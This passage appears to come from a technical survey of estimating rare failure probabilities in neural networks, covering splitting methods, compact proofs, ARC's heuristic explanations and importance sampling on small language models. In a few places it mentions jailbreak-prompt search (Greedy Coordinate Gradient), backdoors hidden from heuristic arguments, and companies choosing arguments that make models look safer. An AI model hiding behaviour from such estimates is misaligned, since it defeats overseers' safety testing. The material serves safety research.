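| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

If the splitting test misses nothing, the share of pictures whose label no allowed change alters lies between the values in the two columns. The test took about one second per picture, and the verifier took six to nine. The test also worked on full-sized photographs. For ResNet50, a 50-layer classifier, at the lowest noise level and with a threshold of 10^−15, it took about 1,500 runs per photograph, and 81 of 100 photographs passed.

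### Following the gradient

Random moves are inefficient because most of them lower the score. In 2023, Tit and colleagues therefore used the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel affects the score. The gradient is quick to compute because training a network uses the same kind of calculation. The new moves are still partly random but tend in the direction that raises the score, and an acceptance rule corrects for this tendency so that the estimate stays unbiased. The method also replaces the sharp thresholds with weights that gradually favour higher scores.

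On an MNIST digit, 10 of these moves per level were enough to get a result that took at least 500 moves with Webb and colleagues' method. The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in moves, because each new move requires several runs of the network and its gradient. On a simple problem with a known answer, using the gradient helped only a little when the probability was one in a million, but a lot when it was one in a trillion.

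The most worrying result for the older method, splitting with random moves, came from ResNet18, a photo classifier with about 11 million parameters. The method estimated the failure probability as zero, even with many copies and moves, while the gradient methods found failures and gave a positive estimate.

### Estimates, confidence statements and proofs

These methods produce several kinds of statement, which can look alike in a table of results.

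| Result | Kind of statement | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy copy with the wrong label | Proof that the network can fail | Nothing more, since anyone can run the network on it |
| A verifier's certificate | Proof that no allowed change alters the label | A correct verifier and control of rounding errors |
| PROVERO's verdict | Confidence statement about p | Independent draws from the stated noise |
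| A pass in the two-copy test | Confidence statement about p | The same, plus chains that run long enough |
| A value of p from splitting | Estimate | Chains that run long enough and find every important group of failures |

Sampling can also support a guarantee against an attacker. In randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of its input and returns the most common label. If the correct label comes up at least 99% of the time under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then no change to the picture smaller than 2.33σ can alter the most common label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The step from 99% to 2.33σ is proven, but the 99% is estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times per picture. *Should We Pay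 This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation, but their guarantees are marginal, which means they hold on average over inputs and not for each one.

### Failures the chain never reaches

The 99% confidence of the two-copy test assumes that each replacement copy is an independent draw. Tit and colleagues prove that this becomes true as the number of moves grows, but they don't show that 40 moves are enough. Of 225 cases on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the test passed nine that a complete verifier did not certify. They say this happened because their threshold of 10^−50 was not low enough.

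That explanation seems doubtful. With five inputs, each side of a cube with that probability would be a ten-billionth of the allowed range, which is usually too small for 32-bit numbers to resolve. It seems at least as likely that the chains never reached the failures. Ten repetitions gave the same nine errors, so agreement between runs did not show that the results were correct.

For example, suppose a picture has two groups of failures. The score rises gradually towards the first group, which has a probability of one in a billion. The second has a probability of one in a million, but it lies in a small pocket surrounded by low scores, and the whole pocket has a probability of 1 in 100,000. An initial set of 10,000 copies misses the pocket 90% of the time. Later moves can't enter it, because they would have to pass through scores below the threshold. The program then finds only the first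 group and reports one in a billion, which is a thousand times too low. The chance that ten runs would all miss the pocket is 37%.

Engineers who assess structures and machines have the same problem. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that chains in subset simulation, the engineers' name for multilevel splitting, can get trapped in one region and give inaccurate probabilities. They choose the intermediate levels so that samples survive in several directions. *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026) also deals with failures in several separate regions. Both methods should help when the first samples show signs of a distant failure region, but neither can be expected to find a small region when there are no such signs.

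In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) instead use a deliberate attack to find failures, then sample around them. The method depends on how good the attack is, and it can't handle inputs as large as full-sized photographs. Running an attack is still a way to check splitting's estimate with little compute. If the attack finds failures where splitting gave an estimate of zero, the tester should run longer chains or start some of them from those failures.

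### Learning the score from examples

The methods of 2018 to 2023 all rely on a score defined by a hand-written formula. The formula is obvious for a wrong label, but nobody has one for many other failures. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, learn the score from labelled examples. A network converts each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to those of known failures. This extends splitting to failures that people can recognise but can't express as a formula, including harmful answers from chat models.

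The test used 100 MNIST digits with an average failure probability of 0.40%. Ordinary splitting, with settings from earlier research, gave 0.96%. The learned scores gave 0.40%, with an average error about 400 to 500 times smaller. But failures this common don't require splitting, since direct sampling can measure a probability of 0.4% to within 10% in about 25,000 runs. The test therefore provides little evidence about digits whose failures are rare.

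Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the chains behave as assumed, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability with 95% confidence, no matter when the user stops the program. This bound limits overestimates, but underestimates are more dangerous in safety work. The method also needs labelled failures to start, and a score based on known failures may lead the chains away from unknown ones.

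### From noise around one picture to a failure rate

Even a perfect estimate of p applies only to the stated noise. For example, a simple classifier might add up 784 pixels and fail if the total rises too far. If independent Gaussian noise has to raise the total by six standard deviations to cause a failure, p is about one in a billion. Making the noise 20% stronger raises p by a factor of about 290. If each pixel instead varies as much as it did under the original noise, but the whole picture gets brighter or darker at once, the changes no longer cancel out. The total then varies 28 times as much, and p rises to 42%.

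Real cameras produce both kinds of change, along with blur, glare and dirt on the lens. If one photograph in a million has a defect that the noise model omits, and the classifier fails on half of those photographs, the true failure probability is at least one in two million. An estimate of 10^−30 for pixel noise then has no practical meaning as a failure rate.

Recent work has made the measure more common but has not solved this problem. *PRBench* (2025) is a standard benchmark for the measure, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies it to medical images but still defines the noise as a random change within a fixed distance of the original image. A patient moving during a scan, or a different scanner, can change an image in ways that such noise almost never would.

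A failure rate for the classifier must also average over all the pictures it will process, and those with the highest error rates dominate the average. If noise causes an error 10% of the time on one picture in a hundred, the overall rate is at least 0.1%, however small p is for the other 99. Tit and colleagues note that direct sampling is therefore enough to estimate the overall rate. In the ResNet50 test, 19 of the 100 photographs failed at the lowest noise level, although the test used only photographs that the network labelled correctly without noise. So splitting is most useful for comparing networks on the same pictures, or for a particular input on which an error would be unacceptable.

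## A transformer that finds the largest number: proof against estimate

The tests on image classifiers use no knowledge of how a network arrives at its answers. Such knowledge might shorten a proof, just as a programmer's reasons for why conventional code works shorten a proof about that code. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried using it on a network that picks the largest of four numbers. They wanted to know the network's functional probability, which is the chance that it picks the right number. The network has few enough possible inputs that they could also calculate this probability exactly and compare the results.

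### How the network does it

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind chat models, but with only one layer and no ReLU units. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, each equally likely. It then scores the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

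The main part of the network is an attention head, which divides its attention among the four positions and averages what it reads there, weighted by attention. Gross and colleagues worked out what the head does by mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering a network's weights into a procedure that people can understand. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. In the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31, the 50 gets billions of times as much attention as the 31. With one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only about 53% of the total, which leaves a much smaller margin.

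This description is slightly incomplete. The copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, though all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000. The order of the numbers has a small effect, and so does the last number, which also influences the scores through a path that bypasses the head.

### Long proofs and short ones

Each proof consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a general argument that the result can never exceed the true accuracy. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

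The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence and gives the exact accuracy. Doubling the range of numbers would make the proof 32 times as long.

The cubic proof uses the fact that the head takes averages. For the sequence 12, 50, 7, 31, it checks simpler sequences that also have 50 as the largest number and 31 as the last, but contain only one of 12 and 7. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original, because the original's scores are a mixture of theirs, and a wrong answer that scores below the right one in every simpler sequence also scores below it in the mixture. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64^3 (about 262,000). It loses some accuracy because it counts the original as an error if the network fails on any of the simpler sequences. Doubling the range of numbers makes the proof eight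 times as long.

The sub-cubic proofs consider two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the third. For example, a proof can find the most harmful last number once and use it in every case, instead of checking how each last number combines with each largest number. Gross and colleagues tried 100 variants, and the table shows some of them, with averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Failure probability at most |
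|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% (exact) |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the errors | 4 million | 0.0003% | 99.9997% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, but its upper limit on the failure probability is about 60 times the true value. The best sub-cubic proof gives a limit about 370 times the true value. Simplifying further saves hardly any computation in a network this small, and the crudest version guarantees a correct answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

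By the rule of three, 64 correct answers in a row would support the cubic proof's limit with 95% confidence, so the proof isn't needed to get that number. The proof is more useful as a test of how well we understand the head, because a proof this short can succeed only if the description of the head is roughly right. Among the sub-cubic proofs that simplify the attention calculation, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely.

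### Why shorter proofs prove less

A short proof replaces part of the network with something simpler and accounts for the difference with an error term. The proof has to cover the case where every error term takes its most harmful value, unless it can rule that case out.

Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The sum is always z, so its minimum is −1. A proof that saves time by minimising each part separately gets 0 for the first and −11 for the second, but the score can't reach the resulting bound of −11 because y would have to be 0 and 1 at once. Moving the average of the second part, −10y, into the first cancels the two terms and gives the correct minimum of −1. Gross and colleagues used this trick in their sub-cubic proof, and without it the proved accuracy would have been 34.9% instead of 70.2%. They knew where to apply it because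 they knew which parts of the network hardly vary with which numbers.

Often there is no such pattern to use. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices (tables of weights), and the product has one dominant component, about 600 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with that component causes only a small error. Replacing each matrix with its own dominant component would take less computation, and those errors are small too. But when Gross and colleagues assumed the errors combine in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

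Small errors usually cancel. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically around 1, but in the worst case it is 100. To use the smaller figure, a proof would have to show that the positive and negative errors mostly cancel.

Depth makes this worse, as a formula from *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) illustrates:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error.

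Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the upper limit on the error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two and 0.13 after three. It reaches about 295 after ten, though the real error may stay tiny throughout.

### Proofs for other networks

Researchers have extended the method to a few other networks, most of them also very small. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. They found that the network's ReLU layer approximates an integral, with each unit calculating the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the layer on every input.

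Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Checking every input shows that all the networks are always right and takes 2.2 seconds per network. A proof that uses their explanation of how the networks work takes 0.75 seconds and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For about half of the networks the proof guarantees nothing, and many of these were found to work differently from what the explanation describes.

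An older explanation of the same networks led to a bound of 0% every time, although Wu and colleagues agree that it contains correct observations. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a loose one is only weak evidence against it, since the proof may have been more conservative than necessary. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) is more positive about the method, presenting compact proofs as a way to test any explanation of a network's mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity.

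All these proofs took a lot of work by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate them and tests it on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The method trains a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in several layers as a combination of a few features. A general recipe then turns any crosscoder into a proof. The proof covers each feature's effect separately, so interactions between features add error terms. At a typical unit, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the combined strength of all features. Penalizing such interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder described the activations almost as accurately as before. The method gave a meaningful bound for single layers, but the error terms for the whole model were still too large to prove anything.

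AI can now write long proofs, so the need for manual work is less of a problem than it was in 2024, but the error terms are a separate problem. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) on scaling up compact proofs listed the exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem and suggested handling noise with further training, sampling or heuristic arguments.

### The digits of π

The last of these suggestions comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment and funded the project by Gross and colleagues. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that proofs are unworkable for large networks in the long run. A proof must account for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with why the network works. To keep the resulting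 error terms small, it would have to show that the parts do not interact in a way that makes the errors add up, which is hard because it means proving a lack of structure.

ARC's example is the decimal expansion of π. About one digit in ten should be a 0, because the digits seem random and nobody knows of any reason for 0 to be more or less common than the others. But a proof would have to rule out every hidden pattern in infinitely many digits, which ARC considers out of reach.

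ARC's alternative is to assume that there is no structure until somebody points some out. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the rule for two events A and B. If we know the probability of each and nothing about how they are related, our best guess is

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

They illustrate it with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, about one number in 190 would start such a pair. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate to about one in 145.

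The same reasoning can also fail badly. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair of primes of the form x and x + 1. Yet the reasoning again predicts that about one number in 190 starts such a pair, and that there are infinitely many of them. The estimate drops to zero once somebody notices that one of the two numbers must be even.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an account of this kind a heuristic explanation. It leads to a best estimate that can be revised, whereas a proof would give a guarantee. Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. According to its paper *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and an algorithm would read it.

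For rare failures, such an estimate could take far less computation than sampling. Christiano and colleagues note that it takes about 2^256 samples to distinguish a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512, while for many circuits a heuristic argument can tell them apart with very little computation.

### An estimate for the largest number

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied this idea at ARC to a transformer of the same design. This transformer returns the largest of ten different numbers, instead of four that may repeat. There are about 5.5 × 10^17 possible sequences, and running the model on all of them at a million per second would take about 17,000 years. Wu estimated the soft accuracy, which is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer. One minus the soft accuracy is the failure probability when the model samples its answers from its output probabilities.

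The program goes through the possible largest numbers one by one. For each, it works out from the weights how the attention scores vary across random sequences, and it summarises each distribution by ten averages, one for each tenth of the values. Up to this point the calculation is exact apart from rounding into tenths. From then on, the program presumes independence at several steps:

- When it turns the scores into shares of attention, it treats the scores at different positions as unrelated.
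- When it calculates the effect of each position on the output, it treats the share of attention as unrelated to the number at that position.
- When it adds up the contributions to an answer's score, and when it turns the scores of all the answers into probabilities, it again treats the quantities it combines as unrelated.

The second assumption is false, since larger numbers get more attention, but it evidently causes little error for the trained model. The estimate was 0.99992 and the true value 0.99990. These correspond to failure rates of 8 and 10 in 100,000, so the estimated failure rate is about 20% too low. Computing the estimate took about three seconds on Wu's computer.

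Wu's estimate looks far more accurate than the proofs for the four-number networks, which gave limits at least 60 times the true failure probability. But Gross and colleagues' proven limits can't be too optimistic, whereas an estimate can be, and Wu's was. The estimate was less accurate when Wu added random noise to all of the model's weights. Over 100 such models, the estimated accuracy was on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Sampling could probably have measured all these accuracies just as quickly, so the experiment mainly shows that the approach can work on a network whose accuracy is easy to check.

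### Surprise accounting

ARC also needs a way to tell a good heuristic explanation from a bad one. For proofs, a good explanation gives a short proof and a tight bound, but length and tightness have different units. Surprise accounting measures both sides in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left once we have the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so an event with probability 1/2 has 1 bit and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits. The surprise of an explanation counts the times something in it happened to fit for no apparent reason, and a lower total means a better explanation.

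ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. It has two halves, made of AND, OR and NOT gates, that look random and read the same eight inputs. A final gate combines their results. The circuit returns TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 combinations of inputs, and the task is to explain why.

Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so there is 1 bit of surprise in the output for each of the 256 inputs.

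The simplest clue is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so specifying which takes 1 bit. An OR gate returns TRUE unless both inputs are FALSE, so it returns TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. The remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, which brings the total to 107.25 bits with the 1 bit for the gate.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half, making 15 pairs. In the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both have one or neither does. This takes 15 more bits. The two halves now tend to output different values, because the partners next to the inputs always have opposite values. If we still treat the AND and OR gates as random, the correlation shrinks by half at each layer, from −1 to −0.125 at the final gate.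 The chance that the final gate returns TRUE is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17.

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. There are seven such pairs, which add 7 bits. "Not (a and b)" means the same as "not a, or not b", so the bottom half is the opposite of the top half. For any input, one half is TRUE, so the output is always TRUE and no surprise is left.

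| What the explanation includes | Estimated chance of TRUE | Surprise of explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| Final OR gate | 75% | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Final OR gate and NOT gates | 78.125% | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| All gates | 100% | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

A better explanation is unlikely, because ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and adding its opposite. More generally, ARC proposes comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to look for a better explanation. The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but this isn't always the case. For a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best explanation may be that the output behaves as if it were random.

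The NOT gates add 15 bits and save barely more than that, so someone judging progress by the total might have stopped there and estimated a failure probability of about 22%, when the true value is zero.

A reader asked ARC how this could work in practice, since the example starts from a fact already checked on every input. ARC suggested starting from a sample. If the model never fails in a million runs, one looks for the best explanation of a failure probability below one in a million and uses it to calculate how low the probability is. Another option is to explain the model's average performance first and then adjust the explanation to focus on rare failures.

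### When can we rely on such an estimate?

Wrongly treating lost messages as independent would make an address clash between the devices that choose their own network addresses look a thousand times less likely than it is. An overlooked dependence inside a neural network can distort a heuristic estimate in the same way, and if the estimate makes a failure look very rare, people may not run enough tests to notice the error.

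Christiano and colleagues accept that their estimates can be overturned, and they warn that the probabilities attached to an estimate don't include this risk. They also show that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. If somebody proves that A is +1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the new estimate is further off than the old one. Christiano and colleagues expect that somebody who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. A company could therefore make its own model look safer by choosing which true facts to point out, so anyone relying on an estimate would need to know how the company searched for those facts.

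It is also unclear what "random" should mean when nothing is known. In the circuit, specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit because AND and OR seem equally likely. If most circuits of this type ended in an OR, it would take less. A trained network has no such obvious default, and an analyst has to choose which quantities to treat as independent. Wu used ten averages per distribution, and using more consistently lowered the estimate.

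Mathematicians have the same difficulty with the primes, and decide informally when they can treat them as random. Christiano and colleagues wanted general rules to replace such judgement. They listed six properties that a good estimation method should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no method with all six. ARC later proposed that a method should also be unable to predict its own errors. ARC tried to make this precise, but ran into obstacles even in simple problems and left the question open.

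One critic, who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, concluded that the whole programme was a mistake. The critic thought logic and statistics were separate subjects, and that arguments like the one about twin primes happened to involve both. DNA interests both chemists and information theorists, the critic pointed out, but that doesn't mean a theory unites their fields.

The critic later retracted part of this after talking with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. The principle is that if a circuit has a property that would be extremely unlikely by chance, something in the circuit's structure explains it. The explanation may have to combine both kinds of reasoning, since one part of a circuit may behave as it does because a theorem is true, while another part is best described as random. The critic now thinks finding such explanations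 is a real and interesting problem.

The critic also expects any very general version of the principle to fail, because some true statements have no proof and because cryptography can hide the reason for a behaviour from anyone without the secret key. Heuristic arguments would then be unlikely to expose a model that hides its behaviour this way. The critic would like ARC to spend less time on universal questions and more on particular systems, and thinks it is already doing so.

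The remaining question is when a search for structure has been thorough enough. ARC's test for this compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation. It worked for the circuit because the circuit's designer knew exactly how it was built. For a trained network, somebody would have to measure how much optimisation went into the weights. ARC expects it would have to build the explanation during training, partly to account for any backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted. Wu hadn't done the full accounting even for the ten-number transformer, and strongly suspected that the explanation uses more bits than the test allows.

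The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continues to pursue this programme, which its returning executive director calls "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. It still uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a network, but according to ARC's *AlgZoo*, it in practice measures how far its estimates are from the truth. It also aims for estimates at least as accurate as those from sampling with the same amount of computation, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the matching sampling principle. These tests are much easier to apply than a proof of thoroughness, but they need a known true value, which is hard to get for failures too rare to sample.

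## Small language models: the chance of a rare token

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating tiny probabilities in cases where the true values were known. They chose language models small enough to run more than four billion times and measured how often each one produced particular rare tokens. They then ran the methods with about 1/65,000 of that computation and compared the estimates with the measured values.

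### The benchmark

A language model calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. The models in this experiment had a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and always output the token with the highest logit. A model "failed" if it output one chosen target token, such as "tree". The word is harmless, but a program can check for it exactly, so nobody has to judge whether the model failed.

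The three models were transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web pages and computer code. Wu and Hilton ran them on eight kinds of random input, including:

- strings of hexadecimal digits
- tokens from Python programs, ending in a colon
- "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", followed by capital letters and punctuation
- random English words

In all eight kinds of input, each token is independent of the others. For each model and kind of input, Wu and Hilton ran 2^32 samples (about 4.3 billion) and picked 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method enough computation for about 2^16 model runs (65,536) per target. In that many runs, direct sampling would produce even the most common targets less than once on average, and the rarest about 0.00007 times.

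The measured values have sampling errors too. A target with a probability of one in 10 million turned up about 430 times, which gives an error of about 5%. A target with a probability of one in a billion turned up only about four times, so its error is about 48%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Let D(x) be the probability of the input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the model outputs the target on x and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the sum over all inputs

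p = Σ D(x) f(x).

Now choose another distribution G, and multiply and divide each term by G(x):

p = Σ G(x) × [D(x)/G(x)] × f(x).

This is the average of f(x) D(x)/G(x) over inputs drawn from G. A tester can therefore draw inputs from G, score each failing input as D(x)/G(x) and every other input as zero, and average the scores. The estimate is unbiased as long as G can produce every failing input that D can.

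Suppose an input consists of two tokens, each drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones, and the model fails only on "red red". Then p is one in a million, and direct sampling needs about 100 million runs for an error of 10%. A tester who suspects the word "red" can choose it half the time in each position, and one of the other 999 tokens the rest of the time. A quarter of the draws now fail, each with a weight of (1/1,000,000)/(1/4), or four in a million. The average is still one in a million, and 300 draws are enough for an error of 10%.

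The same G works badly if the model also fails on "blue blue". The true probability is then two in a million, but G produces "blue blue" only about once in 4 million draws. Almost every tester who makes 300 draws will report about one in a million, half the true value. A tester who draws "blue blue" must give it a weight of about 4 and will report a failure probability above 1%, thousands of times too high.

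In principle, the best G contains only failing inputs, in their original proportions. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer, but building this G requires already knowing p. Hilton explains in *Low probability estimation* that, in practice, the tester wants to make failing inputs much more common while keeping them representative. An attack, by contrast, only has to find one failing input.

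In *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) shows how much the choice of G matters, using a project with ten tasks of random length. The project takes more than 70 days about three times in 100,000. Owen first made every task four times as long on average, which made long projects common, but one of the 10,000 draws then carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that usually determine the finishing date worked much better. With 200,000 draws, the error was about 1%, and direct sampling would have needed about 1,200 times as many draws for the same accuracy.

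Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions the number of draws needed is about e^K, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For rare failures, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) compares G with the original distribution restricted to failing inputs. If G is the original distribution, K is ln(1/p), so e^K is 1/p, about the number of draws direct sampling needs to see a failure. With far fewer than e^K draws, the estimate is usually too low, which is dangerous in a safety test, and the draws may give no sign of the error.

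### Two ways to choose the new distribution

Wu and Hilton's simpler version, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, adjusts the probability of each token in each position separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much putting the token in that position would raise the target's logit, averaged over many inputs. If the estimated rise is s, the method multiplies the token's original probability by e^(s/T), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The setting T controls how strongly G favours tokens that raise the logit. When s = 2T, the token's probability grows about sevenfold relative to that of a token with no effect.

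The weights are easy to calculate because the tokens remain independent, but the method can't represent combinations of tokens. If the model outputs the target only when the last two tokens are identical, no token is helpful by itself, so there is no good basis for favouring one over another.

The other version, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, scores whole inputs. It makes G(x) proportional to D(x) × e^(L/T), where L is the target's logit on the input x. Sampling from G directly would require computing the logit for every possible input, so the method uses a Markov chain. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the long-run frequency of each input match G. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a technique for finding prompts that make chat models ignore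 their safety training.

### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary samples, fits a probability distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. Unlike both versions of importance sampling, it doesn't have to find inputs that produce the target.

The simplest method in the experiment fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the chance of it reaching zero, five standard deviations above the average, is about three in 10 million. This calculation relies on the extreme end of the curve, where there are no samples to check it. Hilton reports that bell curves fitted the bulk of the logits but not the extremes.

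Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption. The model's last layer produces 512 activations, and the logits are weighted sums of these. QLD splits each sample's activations into a part along a single direction and a remainder. The direction is the one in which the smallest change produces the target. QLD assumes the two parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so n samples give n² synthetic ones.

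Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusually large, and each is large on one input in 1,000, independently of the other. Out of 10,000 samples, about ten have a large first part and about ten a large second part, but probably none has both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million synthetic samples, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 produce the target. This gives an estimate of about one in a million, which is correct.

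With 65,536 samples there are 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the runs used to measure the probabilities. For each second part, QLD calculates the range of first parts that would give the target the highest logit, then uses a sorted list to count how many fall within it, so it doesn't have to check every combination. The time needed grows only slightly faster than the number of samples.

QLD requires both parts to contribute about equally to the failure. If the first part alone has to reach a value that occurs once in a million inputs, 10,000 samples probably don't contain it, and recombining them can't create it. The parts must also be independent. If a large first part makes a large second part 20 times as likely, the true probability in the example is 20 in a million. QLD would still estimate one in a million, and the 10,000 original samples would probably contain no failures that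 would reveal the error.

QLD chooses the parts so that they are uncorrelated, but this doesn't make them independent. For example, a number that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it determines the square.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Squared error is a poor score for such estimates. Mistaking one in a billion for one in a million would cost less than a 20% error on a probability of one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

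loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

| Estimate | p/q | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 |
| 10 times too high | 0.1 | 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40 |
| 10 times too low | 10 | 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70 |
| 1,000 times too high | 0.001 | 5.91 |
| 1,000 times too low | 1,000 | 992 |
| Zero | infinite | infinite |

This loss is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true expectation. Suppose someone thinks p is equally likely to be one in a million or one in 100 million. The average loss is then the mean of p divided by q, plus ln q, plus a constant. It is lowest when q equals the mean, about one in 2 million, which is also the overall chance that the next input fails. Scoring by the squared error of the logarithms would reward understating the risk, because the best answer would be one in 10 million, about five times lower.

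A single estimate of zero makes a method's average loss infinite, however good its other 255 estimates are, because p/q grows without limit as q approaches zero. Importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no input that produces the target, which happens often for the rarest targets.

Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates before scoring them, replacing each estimate q with a·q^c + b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss, separately for each method and kind of input, and tested the fit on held-out tokens. The constant b turns estimates of zero into a small positive number. For example, if a method returns zero for tokens with true probabilities around one in 100 million, setting b to one in 100 million makes those estimates about right and barely changes the larger ones.

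### The ranking

After this adjustment, both versions of importance sampling beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell curve. The bell curve did barely better than the best single answer applied to every token, which is roughly what direct sampling amounts to after the adjustment. The results varied a lot between kinds of input.

The independent-token version did better on the smaller models, and the Markov chain version did better on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests that this is because a larger model is less like a simple sum of the effects of its tokens, so combinations of tokens matter more. If this trend continues, adjusting each token separately would work poorly on much larger models.

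The ranking was a setback for ARC, where Wu and Hilton did the work, because QLD is the method based on ARC's presumption of independence. ARC still prefers extrapolation in the long run, since some failures may have triggers that no search can find. The experiment was a limited test of methods that use a network's internals, because QLD uses only the last layer, while importance sampling uses gradients that pass through the whole model.

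### Scoring without the adjustment

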